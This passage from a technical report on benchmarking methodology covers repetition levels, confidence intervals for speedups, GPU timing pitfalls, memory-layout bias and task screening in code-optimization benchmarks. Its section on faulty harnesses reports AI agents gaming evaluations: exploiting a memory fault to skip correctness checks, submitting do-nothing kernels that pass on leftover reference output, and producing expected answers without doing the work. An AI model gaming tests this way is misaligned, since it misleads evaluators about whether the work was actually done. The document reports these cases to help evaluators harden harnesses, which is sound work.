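Kalibera and Jones found an extreme case in lusearch9, whose times varied by 3.4% between iterations in one process and by 30.3% between processes. Someone who ran 1,000 iterations in a single process and treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 3.4% ÷ √1,000, or about 0.1%. Yet a second process would typically differ from the first by about 43% (30.3% × √2). Running one iteration in each of 1,000 processes would give a standard error of about 1%, which accounts for the variation between processes.

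Kalibera and Jones describe a benchmark as having levels of repetition, with iterations at the bottom, process starts above them, and builds above those. Builds count as a level because compiling the same source code twice can produce programs that run at different speeds. An experimenter must repeat the highest level at which chance has a noticeable effect. Repeating the lower levels is optional and only saves time. In their Java tests, rebuilding added more than one percentage point of variation for only one of 24 benchmarks.

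### The best number of repetitions at each level

Iterations are cheap but may not address the main source of variation, while new processes do more but each one has to start and warm up again. The best balance depends on the cost and the variance at each level. Let c_i be the time needed for one more repetition at level i, and V_i the variance that this level contributes by itself. Kalibera and Jones show that the best number of repetitions at level i is

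r_i = √((c_(i+1) ÷ c_i) × (V_i ÷ V_(i+1))), rounded up

For two levels the derivation is short. With n processes and r iterations in each, the variance of the overall average is (V_2 + V_1 ÷ r) ÷ n, and the experiment takes n × (c_2 + r × c_1) seconds. Multiplying the two gives the variance for a fixed amount of time, and n cancels:

V_2 × c_2 + V_1 × c_1 + r × V_2 × c_1 + V_1 × c_2 ÷ r

Only the last two terms depend on r. One grows with r and the other shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the formula.

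The DaCapo benchmark bloat6, which optimizes Java code, takes 35.5 seconds per iteration and 110 seconds to start and warm up a process. The variation is 14.0% between iterations and 2.7% between processes. The formula gives √(110 ÷ 35.5) × (14.0 ÷ 2.7) = 9.1, which is rounded up, so each process should run 10 timed iterations. For lusearch9, where nearly all the variation is between processes, the formula gives 0.3, so a single iteration per process is best.

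The following table, calculated from the published figures for bloat6, gives the time needed to reach a standard error of 1%.

| Iterations per process | Processes needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 8.2 hours |
| 5 | 47 | 3.8 hours |
| 10 | 27 | 3.5 hours |
| 20 | 18 | 4.1 hours |
| 100 | 10 | 10.2 hours |

Anything from 5 to 20 iterations works almost equally well, so rough estimates of the variances and of the time repetition takes at each level are good enough. Kalibera and Jones suggest getting these estimates from a trial experiment with 20 to 30 repetitions at each level. V_1 is the average variance of the iterations within a process. V_2 is the variance of the process averages, minus V_1 divided by the number of iterations. The subtraction removes the variance that iteration noise alone adds to the process averages. For bloat6, the process averages varied by 3.7% before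 this correction and 2.7% after it. If the corrected variance is zero or negative, that level needs no repetition of its own.

The same formula gives the number of processes to run per build. Suppose a build takes 20 minutes, as it did for Kalibera and Jones's Java system, and builds differ by 1%. With bloat6's figures for processes, 110 seconds and 2.7%, the formula gives √(1,200 ÷ 110) × (2.7 ÷ 1) = 8.9, or nine processes per build.

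The number of repetitions at the highest level depends on how small a difference the experimenter needs to detect. The formula doesn't set this number, because more repetitions at that level always improve the precision. Bloat6 needs 18 processes for a 95% interval of ±2.5%, and lusearch9 needs 548.

### A confidence interval for the speedup

The interval for one version's average time uses the process averages as its data points, not the individual iterations. With n processes, its half-width is

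h = t × (standard deviation of the process averages) ÷ √n

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from few values. For a 95% interval it is 2.09 with 20 processes and 2.78 with five.

A speedup is a ratio of two uncertain averages, and Kalibera and Jones recommend an interval for such ratios that the statistician Edgar Fieller published in 1954. Let O and N be the average times of the old and new versions, and h_O and h_N their half-widths. The limits for the speedup O ÷ N are

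(O × N ± √((O × N)² − (O² − h_O²) × (N² − h_N²))) ÷ (N² − h_N²)

Suppose the old program takes 10.0 seconds and the new one takes 8.0, each with a half-width of 0.2 seconds. The speedup is 1.25, and the formula gives an interval from 1.21 to 1.29.

Many people, including Georges and colleagues, instead check whether the two separate intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. If the new program takes 9.7 seconds, the separate intervals (9.8 to 10.2 and 9.5 to 9.9) overlap, which suggests there may be no difference. But the interval for the speedup runs from 1.002 to 1.061, which just excludes 1. The speedup interval also shows how large the improvement could plausibly be, which an overlap check doesn't.

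Fieller's interval assumes that the averages are roughly normally distributed. In a longer report, *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, Kalibera and Jones (2020) also describe a bootstrap method without this assumption. It draws processes at random from the data, with replacement, then draws iterations within each chosen process and calculates the ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. Either method would improve on common practice. Kalibera and Jones surveyed 65 research papers from 2011 that gave a ratio of running times, and only three gave any uncertainty for it.

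### When performance never settles

These methods assume that a process runs at a steady speed once it has warmed up. Antoch, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation Methodology for the Era of No Steady Performance*, tested whether this is true of larger programs. They ran each of 25 workloads from Renaissance, a Java benchmark suite, more than 70 times, for 8 to 8.5 hours each time. On 20 of the workloads, at least some runs ended slower than they had been earlier or never settled. Some runs changed speed suddenly after hours of stable performance.

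Antoch and colleagues traced one shift, which appeared about 3.4 hours into many runs, to the Java system removing certain unused helper code from memory. The system keeps this code after its last use for one second per megabyte of memory that the program may use. The limit was 12 gigabytes, so the system removed the code after a little over 12,100 seconds. The removal changed how the remaining data lay in memory, which changed the program's speed. Changing the memory limit moved the shift to a different time, which confirmed the explanation. Other programs have different causes of this kind, and few people would think to look for them.

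Antoch and colleagues therefore don't try to remove these shifts. They divide each process into segments of steady performance and add segments as a level between processes and iterations. With P processes, S segments in each and M iterations in each segment, the variance of the average is

V_process ÷ P + V_segment ÷ (P × S) + V_iteration ÷ (P × S × M)

They tested the method on about 250,000 simulated experiments for each workload. They report in their summary that its confidence intervals miss the true value up to 20% less often than those of older methods. That figure comes from one workload, scala-doku, where 99% intervals missed 2.62% of the time with the older method and 2.19% with the new one. The older method missed 20% more often than the new one, which makes the reduction 16%. Other ways of calculating the intervals gave reductions of up to 19%. Most workloads showed little or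 no improvement, even though the simulated data followed the model that the new method assumes.

The simulations revealed a bigger problem with having too few processes. A 99% interval should miss the true value 1% of the time, but on average the intervals missed it 3.0% of the time with the normal distribution and 1.8% with Student's t. On one workload, where processes fell into a fast group and a slow group, both methods missed more than 16% of the time. A small sample of processes may come mostly from one group, and then you can't tell from the data that the other exists.

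For most experiments on patches, starting more processes is better than modeling the segments. Each new process begins with a new segment, so running many moderately short processes samples both kinds of variation. Long runs are still worthwhile if the claim is about a server that will run for days.

### Timing GPU kernels

The main processor adds a kernel to the GPU's queue and continues without waiting for it to finish, so a timer that stops immediately after the launch measures only how long the launch took. The harness has to either wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the timer or have the GPU record the time before and after the kernel.

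Waiting also adds time because the main processor may go to sleep, and Korolev found that waking it took about 130 microseconds. This delay affected some versions of the program more than others. It once made one version's slowest timings look four times as long, although its kernel ran at a steady speed. Korolev now times several launches together and divides the total by the number of launches.

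All these overheads distort results more when inputs are very small. Suppose a patch cuts a kernel's time from 2 microseconds to 1, but every measurement includes 5 microseconds of overhead. The measured times are 7 and 6 microseconds, which gives a speedup of 1.17 instead of 2. Larger inputs are the best remedy if they still represent real use.

If the input has to stay small, the harness can time many launches at once. AMD's *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena* (2026) describes an agent benchmark that does this for many of its tasks. After 10 warm-up launches, the harness records a sequence of launches that takes about 1 millisecond, replays it 100 times and averages the results. If recording fails, the harness times launches individually instead, so the times for the original and patched kernels may include different amounts of overhead. AMD warns users to treat a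 speedup as suspect if the two kernels were timed by different methods.

The first launch may also leave the data in the GPU's cache, where the next launch can read them much faster. The harness of *Xe-Forge* (2026), a system for optimizing Intel GPU code, clears the cache before every launch. It also gives the GPU a dummy calculation first, to keep it busy while the main processor queues the timers. Sometimes a second launch does different work from the first. Part of Korolev's program inserts entries into a table, and running it again on the same table would only have found the entries already there, so every launch needed a new table.

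In a real program, the previous kernel leaves some data in the cache, so neither a cold cache nor a warm one is always right for timing. *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State* (2026) reports matrix-multiplication kernels that ran 8% faster at a higher memory clock speed when a profiler timed each one alone. When the kernels ran one after another, as in the real application, they took 12.4% longer on average at the higher speed. Isolated timings can help explain where a speedup comes from, but the score should come from the complete workload.

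Heat can make a patched program's speedup look larger than it is. According to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026), a GPU's clock speed typically varies by 5–15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart. An optimized program often does less work and uses less power, so the GPU stays cooler and can run at a higher clock speed. If the clock is 10% faster for the patched version, a true speedup of 1.10 can appear as 1.21. Locking the clock at a speed the GPU can hold under load, rather than its brief maximum, prevents this.

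Locking the clock far below its normal speed can still distort the comparison. In *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), a profiler's default lock made kernels 1.82 to 1.84 times slower than in production. The lock slows calculations but not the main memory, so calculation takes up a larger share of the running time. Suppose a kernel spends 6 milliseconds calculating and then 4 waiting for memory, and a patch halves the calculation time. At normal speed, the speedup is 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43. At half speed, calculating takes 12 milliseconds before the patch and 6 after, so the speedup is 16 ÷ 10, or 1.6.

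### Speedups that a faulty harness produced

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that writes kernels for Nvidia GPUs, and claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions. Within days, users found that some of the results were false. One found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, according to Import AI's *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025). Another measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*.

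Sakana admitted the fault and apologized. The company said it had made its harness more robust and would revise its paper, according to its statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports a similar trick. The harness runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory. It then frees that memory and runs the new kernel, which receives the same memory for its output but finishes almost immediately because it does nothing. The checker finds the old answer there and accepts it. Overwriting the output memory with meaningless values before each run prevents this.

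Arithmetic can also expose an impossible result. If a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes from memory that delivers at most 2,000 gigabytes per second, it can't finish in less than 2 milliseconds. A measured time of 0.1 milliseconds would mean that the kernel skipped most of the work or that the timer stopped too early.

Errors like these also happen when nobody is trying to beat the test. In Korolev's project, one version of the program skipped a step that the others performed, so it appeared twice as fast as a version that was actually faster. A test on two GPUs showed identical performance because the software ignored the choice of GPU and ran everything on the first one. Korolev noticed only because the result was surprising and the second GPU was using just 8 watts.

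In another case, a kernel took 0.047 milliseconds in one session and 0.060 in each of three later ones, though the timings within the first session looked normal. This error showed up only when the whole session was repeated, and repetition would not have revealed the other two errors. A harness therefore needs its own tests, including a null test that times the unchanged program against itself and should give a speedup close to 1.

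### Instruction counts and simulators

Timings are very noisy, but processors can also count the instructions a program executes, and for a simple program this count barely changes from run to run. It can reveal a 0.5% reduction in work that would take hundreds of timings to detect.

But instructions take different amounts of time, mainly because some have to wait for data from memory. In Korolev's comparison, the Rust version executed fewer instructions than the CUDA C++ version but was still slower, because it read shared data in a way that bypassed the GPU's fastest cache every time. In the Renaissance workload that changed speed after 3.4 hours, instruction counts were essentially the same before and after the change. An agent scored on instruction counts could therefore get credit for a patch that slows the program down, and it would get none for a better memory layout that doesn't change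 the number of instructions. Counts are most useful for explaining a measured speedup, or as a quick first check on whether a small change to CPU code had any effect.

A simulator, a program that imitates a processor, can account for caches and waiting times. A deterministic simulator gives the same result on every run, unaffected by other programs, heat or clock changes. Simulators also let experimenters test a patch for hardware they don't have. But detailed simulators are far slower than real processors, so experimenters usually have to run shorter workloads, and the results are only as accurate as the simulator's model of the hardware.

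A repeatable result can still be uncertain. Kalibera and Jones point out that a deterministic simulator is unrealistic because real machines vary, and they count a single simulated time as a result that ignores uncertainty. If a small change in the starting conditions would change the simulated time by 2%, a simulated speedup of 1% is no more trustworthy than a measured one with the same amount of noise.

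## Removing bias that repetition cannot reveal

Careful timing reduces random error, but a fixed feature of the setup may still favor one version of a program on every run. One such feature is where the program's code and data sit in memory, which a developer can change by accident with an edit that seems unrelated to speed.

### How placement changes speed

A memory address determines where in its cache a processor keeps a piece of code or data. If two pieces that a program uses together need the same place, each keeps replacing the other, and the processor has to fetch them again from slower memory. Branch predictors, the circuits that predict which instructions come next, also keep their records by address, so two branches that share a record can worsen each other's predictions.

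Many irrelevant details affect these addresses. On Unix-like systems, each program starts with environment variables, which are text settings such as the user's name and the folders to search for programs. The system loads them into memory before the stack, the area that holds the local variables of running functions, so a longer user name moves the stack. Changing the link order, the order in which a linker is given the program's separately compiled files to join, moves the functions.

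*The Overhead of Non-native Stacks* (2021), a blog post, reports that a function computing Fibonacci numbers slowed from 3.4 to 3.9 seconds when the author added a line to print a message outside the timed part. The slowdown occurred even when the program printed the message after the function had run. The new line had moved the function by 16 bytes. The author then copied the function to 128 different addresses and timed it at each one. The times ranged from 3.33 to 4.54 seconds, a 36% difference.

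*Performance engineering requires stable benchmarks* (2020) gives the example of a change that makes a large set of related programs 5% faster on average, but makes one of them 3% slower because it happens to move some unrelated data. Anyone who tests only that program will measure a 3% slowdown, no matter how many times they run the same build.

### Twelve programs and 33 link orders

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, measured how much these details can distort a comparison. They tested whether the compiler gcc produces faster programs with its O3 setting than with O2, which optimizes less aggressively. They built twelve C programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite, with 33 link orders each: the default, alphabetical order and 31 random ones. For each order, they ran the O2 and O3 versions five times.

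On one machine, the measured effect of O3 on perlbench, a version of the Perl interpreter, ranged from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speedup depending on the link order. The confidence interval for each link order was narrow, so any one of these results would have looked reliable. For five of the twelve programs, whether O3 helped or hurt depended on the link order.

Changing the size of an unused environment variable had a similar effect. It moved the result for the fluid simulation lbm from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speedup. In a tiny loop that only added to three counters, it often slowed the program by about 33% and once by almost 300%. Such extremes are rare in full programs. For the median program, the gap between the best and worst link order was 2 percentage points on the same machine, but 8 points on an older Pentium 4.

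The bias persisted with a different compiler and on a simulator. With Intel's own compiler, the direction of the result depended on link order for ten of the twelve programs. On a simulated processor, link order changed the O3 speedup for the compression program bzip2 from 0.8 to 1.1. Mytkowicz and colleagues could inspect the simulator's code, and traced the difference to whether one heavily used loop fitted into a single cache line, the smallest block a cache stores.

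Even when averaged over the whole suite, the O3 speedup varied by 7% across 66 setups with different memory layouts.

Mytkowicz and colleagues surveyed 133 papers from four leading conferences to see whether other researchers allowed for this bias. Of these, 88 had a section on experimental evaluation, and the median speedup they reported was 10%. Most used several benchmark programs, but none dealt adequately with measurement bias.

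### Moving the program while it runs

Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, point out that two builds of a program are only two samples from a huge set of possible layouts, however often an experimenter runs them. Their tool, Stabilizer, goes through many layouts within a single run. The experimenter compiles the program with the tool, which then works as follows:

1. When the program starts, Stabilizer places a trap at the beginning of each function. The first call to a function triggers the trap, and Stabilizer copies the function to a random address and runs it there.
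2. Every half second, Stabilizer sets the traps again, so each function moves to a new address the next time the program calls it.
3. Stabilizer leaves a random gap of up to 4,096 bytes between the stack areas of successive function calls, and changes the gaps at each re-randomization.
4. When the program requests memory for new data, Stabilizer picks a block at random from a pool of 256.

The total running time is now the sum of many short stretches with different layouts. Lucky and unlucky layouts largely offset each other within each run, and the total tends toward a normal distribution, which makes ordinary statistical tests such as the t-test usable. Curtsinger and Berger consider 30 layouts enough, which takes 15 seconds at the default rate. A workload that finishes in two seconds goes through only about four layouts, so it needs more runs.

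Curtsinger and Berger used Stabilizer to compare the O3 and O2 optimization levels of the LLVM compiler on 18 programs. The difference was statistically significant for nine programs, and O3 was slower on three of those. A test of all 18 programs together gave a p-value of 0.264, so they concluded that the effect of O3 over O2 was indistinguishable from random noise.

O3 changed the speed of individual programs. If it had no effect on any of them, 18 tests at the 5% level would produce about one significant result by chance, and there were nine. But the data don't show that O3 makes programs faster in general. The test of the whole suite was not very sensitive. It gave a p-value of 0.09 for O2 over O1, although that difference was significant for 17 of the 18 programs.

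### How large layout effects are

Kalibera and Jones repeated the link-order experiment on three machines, two with the same types of processor as in the original study. Using Mytkowicz and colleagues' small "training" inputs, they confirmed that changing the link order made running times vary more for nearly all the programs. They then used the full-size inputs on the third, newer machine and built each program 30 times, with a new random layout each time. The running times varied by 1.7% for one program, 1.6% for another and less than 1% for the other ten. Their Java tests also used random layouts for the rebuilds, and rebuilding mattered for only one benchmark.

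The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mytkowicz and colleagues reported the gap between the best and worst of 33 link orders, while Kalibera and Jones reported a standard deviation. If layout effects are roughly normally distributed, the gap between the extremes of 33 values is about 4.2 standard deviations. The 15-point gap for perlbench then corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6%, and the 2-point gap for the median program to about 0.5%. Both experiments suggest that layout matters little for most programs and a lot for a few, and an experimenter can't tell in advance which programs those few are.

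Kalibera and Jones also found that randomizing the layout changed the average running time, which a standard deviation doesn't show, as well as the spread. With random layouts, the program mcf was consistently 6.8% slower than with the compiler's normal layout, and xalancbmk was 3.3% slower.

This supports their warning that Stabilizer's results may include far more variation than real systems have and so may mislead. Stabilizer moves a program's functions every half second, which no ordinary program does. Curtsinger and Berger reply that the tool's overhead, a median of 6.7%, applies equally to both versions of a program. That is reasonable for many changes, but in three programs with many functions, most of the overhead came from randomizing the stack. Stabilizer keeps a separate table of random gaps for every function, and these tables take up space in the cache. A patch that merged many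 functions into a few would remove some of this overhead, so its speedup could look too large.

Whether to measure one layout or average over many depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If a company will install one particular build on its servers, that build's layout is part of its performance. For a patch to a library that thousands of people will compile with different tools, the average is the better measure, because few users will get the test machine's layout.

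### A 3% gain that the patch didn't earn

Almost any patch to compiled code shifts the layout of the rest of the program. Suppose an agent rewrites a function so that it does the same work but is 16 bytes shorter. The functions after it move, one heavily used loop now fits better into the cache, and the program runs 3% faster. Evaluators would measure that 3% gain even if they repeated the timing a thousand times, but the next developer who adds a line may lose it. Patches to Python code don't move the interpreter's machine code, but they can still change where the program's data sits in memory.

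Layout hardly matters when a patch makes a program ten times as fast, but many patches have much smaller effects. Sarıkayak and colleagues found that most of the correct patches language models wrote in SWE-Opt produced no change distinguishable from measurement noise. Suppose that accidental differences in layout vary the measured speedup by 2% from build to build. A patch with no real effect will then appear to give a speedup of at least 3% about 7% of the time, or on about seven tasks in a benchmark of 102. An agent that times its own edits and keeps the ones that look faster will also tend to keep edits that only happened to produce a faster layout.

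If these accidents are independent from task to task, they add an error of only about 0.2% to an agent's average over 102 tasks. But Mytkowicz and colleagues found 7% variation in the suite average, which is a reason not to assume independence, especially if every task runs in the same setup.

Differences between machines or days can be more harmful because they may affect all of an agent's tasks in the same direction. Suppose evaluators time the original programs and agent A's patches on Monday. On Tuesday, the machine is 4% slower, and they time only agent B's patches, comparing the results with Monday's times for the originals. A patch from B that truly cuts a running time from 10 seconds to 8 now takes 8.32 seconds, so its speedup appears to be 1.20 instead of 1.25. Every task has the same error, so adding tasks doesn't reduce it.

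Timing the original programs again on Tuesday would remove this error, but may not be enough if the two machines have different processors. For example, a patch that rearranges data to fit a large cache will do better on the machine that has one.

### A procedure for comparing two agents' patches

Kalibera and Jones divide the influences on an experiment into three groups. Experimenters choose the values of controlled variables, such as the type of machine. Random variables, such as the timing of interruptions, change often and average out. Uncontrolled variables stay fixed for most or all of the experiment without anybody having chosen them, and these cause bias. The remedy is to turn each uncontrolled variable into a controlled or a random one. For two agents, A and B, this leads to the following procedure:

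1. Build the original program, A's patch, B's patch and the reference patch with the same compiler and settings.
2. Make several builds of each version with different memory layouts.
3. On one machine, run each version once in a new process, in random order. This is one round.
4. Return the machine to the same clean state and repeat with a new random order and different builds. If the claim covers several types of machine, run complete rounds on each.
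5. Include null tests: a second copy of the original program under another name, and some patches that do nothing.
6. Calculate each patch's speedup within each round and combine the rounds, with a confidence interval that treats builds and rounds as levels of repetition.
7. Check the cause of any gain that is small, surprising or important to the ranking.

### Varying the setup

Mytkowicz and colleagues call the second step setup randomization. They tested perlbench with every combination of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, running each of the 484 setups three times. O3 had seemed to make the program anywhere from 7% slower to 8% faster. On average, it made the program 0.7% faster (a speedup of 1.007, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.003).

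That interval is probably too narrow, because the 484 setups reuse the same 22 link orders with different environment sizes. If link order alone varies the speedup by 3.6%, as estimated above, the standard error with 22 link orders is about 0.8%, so a speedup of 1.007 is compatible with no effect. Precision depends on the number of independent layouts, just as it depends on the number of processes for ordinary timings.

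Fewer builds are enough for most patches. If layout varies the speedup by 2%, sixteen builds of each version reduce the standard error to 0.5%, enough to detect a true gain of 3%. For a patch that doubles a program's speed, two or three builds are enough to rule out layout as the explanation.

Starting new processes isn't a substitute for making new builds. To protect against attacks, many operating systems start the stack at a random address in each process, which turns the effect of environment size into ordinary noise. Mytkowicz and colleagues switched this randomization off to make their experiments repeatable. Evaluators who do the same to get steadier timings may turn noise into bias. Even when switched on, the protection doesn't fully randomize code layout. In the Fibonacci example, the higher digits of the function's address changed at random, but the last three, where a change had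 caused the slowdown, were the same in every run of the same build.

Curtsinger and Berger note that shuffling the link order moves whole files, so if one function grows, the functions after it still shift. Changing the environment size moves the whole stack but doesn't change the distances within it. Neither method varies other influences, such as the version of a shared library. Experimenters can add variation by shuffling the functions within each file, as Kalibera and Jones did with a modified compiler, or by inserting unused padding.

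### Interleaving the versions

Abedi and Brecht (2017), in *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments*, show how much the order of runs can matter. They took results from benchmarks that other researchers had run every hour for a month on Amazon's cloud, and labeled some as system A and the rest as system B, so any apparent difference between the systems was false.

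Twenty consecutive results from one system were assigned to A, and the next 20 from the same system to B. In twelve of the fourteen records, the 95% confidence intervals for A and B did not overlap in 4% to 15% of comparisons. In the other two records, they always overlapped. With steady, normally distributed measurements, the intervals should fail to overlap less than 1% of the time. In the worst case, one group of results appeared to be 37.8% better than the other.

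Alternating between A and B removed nearly all of these false differences, because both systems then ran through the same good and bad periods. But in one record, every second result was worse, so strict alternation gave most of the bad results to the same system. Choosing a new random order for each round removed the problem.

Order can also matter because one program can leave behind something that affects the next, such as cached data, a changed setting or a hot processor. In *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) ran 25 benchmarks about 2.3 million times on more than 1,700 servers. They used a fixed order in about half of the sessions and a random order in the rest, and reinstalled the operating system before each session. In 72% of the 1,880 combinations of test and machine type they compared, the confidence intervals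 for the median under fixed and random order didn't overlap.

Duplyakin and colleagues conclude that order could change an experiment's conclusions in those cases. They did not show that it would, because they compared each test with itself and not with a competitor, and a shift that affects two competitors equally leaves their ranking unchanged. They had enough data to detect even small shifts, but many shifts were not small, with the difference averaging 8% for memory tests and 7.3% for processor tests. Only 4 of the 56 recent papers they surveyed stated the order of their runs.

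If evaluators always time the original first, then A's patch, then B's, B's patch may benefit each time from files that the earlier runs loaded into memory. Randomizing the order spreads this advantage across the versions, and a full reset between runs removes most of it. A reset may make the test less realistic if users normally run the program on a busy machine.

Versions can even run at the same time. Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020), in *Duet Benchmarking*, started two programs together on separate processor cores of one rented machine and calculated the speedup from each pair of timings. An outside disturbance then tends to affect both programs. Compared with randomly interleaved runs, this made the confidence intervals 5 times narrower on average for Java and Scala benchmarks and 37 times narrower for SPEC CPU 2017. The advantage almost disappeared when they randomly re-paired the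 timings, which shows that it came from disturbances affecting both programs at once.

The original and patched programs disturb each other when they run in parallel. A patched program that uses less memory bandwidth leaves more for the original, which makes the patch's advantage look smaller. Parallel runs are good for detecting small differences on noisy machines, but separate runs are better for measuring the size of a gain that involves memory.

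### Null tests

Abedi and Brecht's comparison is a null test, and evaluators can run one on a whole benchmark. They submit one set of patches under two agent names and run both through the complete scoring process. Any difference between the two scores comes from the process. If the scores typically differ by 2 points, a 2-point lead between real agents is little evidence that one is better. The test would be especially useful for benchmarks such as EffiBench and Mercury, which run each program only once, according to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026).

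This kind of null test doesn't detect layout bias, because two copies of the same build have the same layout. To detect it, you need null patches, which change the program without changing the work it does, for example by adding unused data or reordering functions. Suppose twenty null patches to one program give speedups between 0.97 and 1.04. An agent's patch with a speedup of 1.03 in a single build is unremarkable, even if its timing error is only 0.1%, while a patch with a speedup of 1.15 is far outside the range.

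A null test detects only the errors that affect it. If the machine has an instruction that suits A's patches particularly well, two copies of the original program will still run at the same speed, so the test will miss this bias.

### Checking why a patch is faster

Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend a second defense, causal analysis. The experimenter changes the supposed cause while keeping everything else the same, measures again, and checks whether the effect changes as expected.

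They used this method to test their own explanation, that environment size mattered because it moved the stack. If so, fixing the stack's starting address should make the effect disappear. It did for eleven of the twelve programs. The exception was perlbench, which copies its environment variables into the heap, the area for longer-lived data, when it starts. When they fixed the heap's position too, the effect became much smaller.

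The same approach works for patches. Suppose an agent explains that its patch is 3% faster because it no longer copies a list on every call. An evaluator can restore the copying and keep the rest of the patch. If the gain remains, the explanation is wrong. The evaluator can also make the list longer, which should increase the gain, or add padding that moves the function, which should leave the gain roughly unchanged.

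A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, gives another check. If the code that the patch changed took only 1% of the original running time, even removing it completely would give a speedup of 1.01. A measured speedup of 1.03 must then come partly from something else, such as a change in layout or an effect on other code.

Comparing the patch with the human expert's solution can also help. *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?* (2025) classifies patches by whether they address the same bottleneck as the developer's solution or a different part of the code. A different target is a good reason to examine a small gain more closely, though the agent may have found an opportunity the expert missed.

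Hardware counters can suggest explanations but rarely confirm them. When Mytkowicz and colleagues compared the fastest and slowest environment sizes for perlbench, 42 of the 340 kinds of events they counted differed by more than 25%. One of these, delayed reads from memory, was ten times as frequent in one case as in the other. It was a plausible cause, but they couldn't confirm it because the processor didn't report which instructions were responsible. Among 340 counts, some will differ for unrelated reasons, so an explanation found this way needs a separate test.

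Very large gains need a causal check for a different reason. A shortcut that works only in the test can make a program 50 times as fast, which a change in layout can't do. Cui and colleagues examined extreme speedups by running hidden tests and reading the agents' code and logs. On a task to speed up an equation solver, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had independently found the same way to produce the expected answers without doing the intended work. Cui and colleagues discarded such results and reran the tasks with stricter rules. They propose counting a gain only if it remains when the evaluators replace the workload or the test data with equivalent ones.

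## Screening tasks for a speedup larger than the noise

Even careful, unbiased timing can't separate two agents on a task that allows almost no speedup. Suppose the human expert's patch cuts a running time from 10.00 seconds to 9.97. Agent A finds the whole improvement and agent B submits an empty patch. Their speedups differ by 0.3%, while chance differences in memory layout can shift a build's running time by 2%. Timing the same two builds repeatedly would not remove that shift. Averaging over many builds would work in principle, but evaluators would need about 800 builds of each patch to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.1%.

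A pass mark doesn't help either. If the reference patch gives no real speedup and the typical timing error is 3%, an empty patch would reach GSO's pass mark, which is 95% of the reference patch's speed, about 95% of the time.

These tasks also make differences between agents harder to detect. Suppose 100 of 140 tasks have no speedup to find, and agent A beats agent B by an average of 4 percentage points on the other 40. Over all 140 tasks, the average gap is only 1.1 points, but every task still adds timing error. If the error is the same size on each task, dropping the 100 tasks makes the gap nearly twice as large relative to its standard error.

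### How three benchmarks admit a task

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency all start from changes that developers once made to real projects, and all check that the change made something faster.

GSO screens tasks by requiring a fixed minimum speedup. A language model identifies code changes that look like optimizations and writes performance tests for them, and Shetty and colleagues run the tests on the code before and after each change. According to Chen and colleagues, every selected test must run at least 1.2 times as fast after the change, with a fallback threshold of 1.1 for tasks that have few tests.

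SWE-Perf uses the projects' own unit tests, which are short checks that the code works. He and colleagues select them as follows:

1. Run each test three times on the old and new code, and keep it if the average time falls by more than 30%.
2. Warm up the environment and run the remaining tests 20 times on each version.
3. Discard outliers, meaning timings that lie too far outside the middle half of the data. The limit is the width of that middle half.
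4. Calculate the same cautious minimum gain that SWE-Perf uses for scoring, with the Mann–Whitney test and a cut-off of p below 0.1. This test sorts all the timings together and checks whether one version's tend to rank lower.
5. Keep the test if this minimum gain is above 5%.

SWE-fficiency compares the gain with the noise. Ma and colleagues describe how two annotators spent about 200 hours writing workloads for 1,041 candidate changes, guided by the developers' own descriptions. A candidate stays only if

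average time before − average time after > 2 × standard deviation of the times after

and 498 did.

A p-value tends to shrink as timings accumulate, so a significance test alone would eventually let in a speedup of 0.1%. SWE-Perf's 5% minimum guards against that. SWE-fficiency's rule uses the spread of single timings, not the standard error of their average, so extra timings don't make it easier to pass. But it has no minimum gain, so a program whose timings vary by 0.1% could qualify with an improvement of 0.3%. GSO does set a threshold, but it doesn't account for how noisy a particular program is.

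Testing many workloads also makes a false positive more likely. If a change has no effect and an experimenter tries 20 independent workloads, the chance that at least one looks significant is 88% with a cut-off of 0.1 and 4% with a cut-off of 0.002. *FormulaCode* (2026), another optimization benchmark, uses the 0.002 cut-off and drops a task if none of its workloads passes. It also repeats the filtering with the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of n p-values with the cut-off divided by n, the next with the cut-off divided by n − 1, and so on until one fails.

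SWE-Perf searched on a much larger scale. Versions of the library xarray average over 220,000 tests each, and with that many tests, some three-run average runtimes will fall by 30% through luck alone. He and colleagues had 1,696 candidate tasks with apparent 30% gains after the first step, but only 140 showed a reliable gain of even 5% under the stricter measurements.

### Replaying 740 reference patches

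Chen and colleagues tested whether the admitted tasks still met their own benchmarks' rules on other machines. They replayed all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud machine introduced between 2019 and 2025, two with Intel processors and two with AMD. Each machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory. The oldest type was the one GSO and SWE-fficiency originally used. They replayed each patch three times on each type with the official workloads, for a total of twelve replays per patch.

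Six tasks did not run everywhere. Of the four from GSO, one produced a wrong output, one had a missing download, one had an image that failed to decode, and one needed a processor instruction that was not available on every machine. The two from SWE-Perf lacked software they depended on. The counts below treat all six as failures.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
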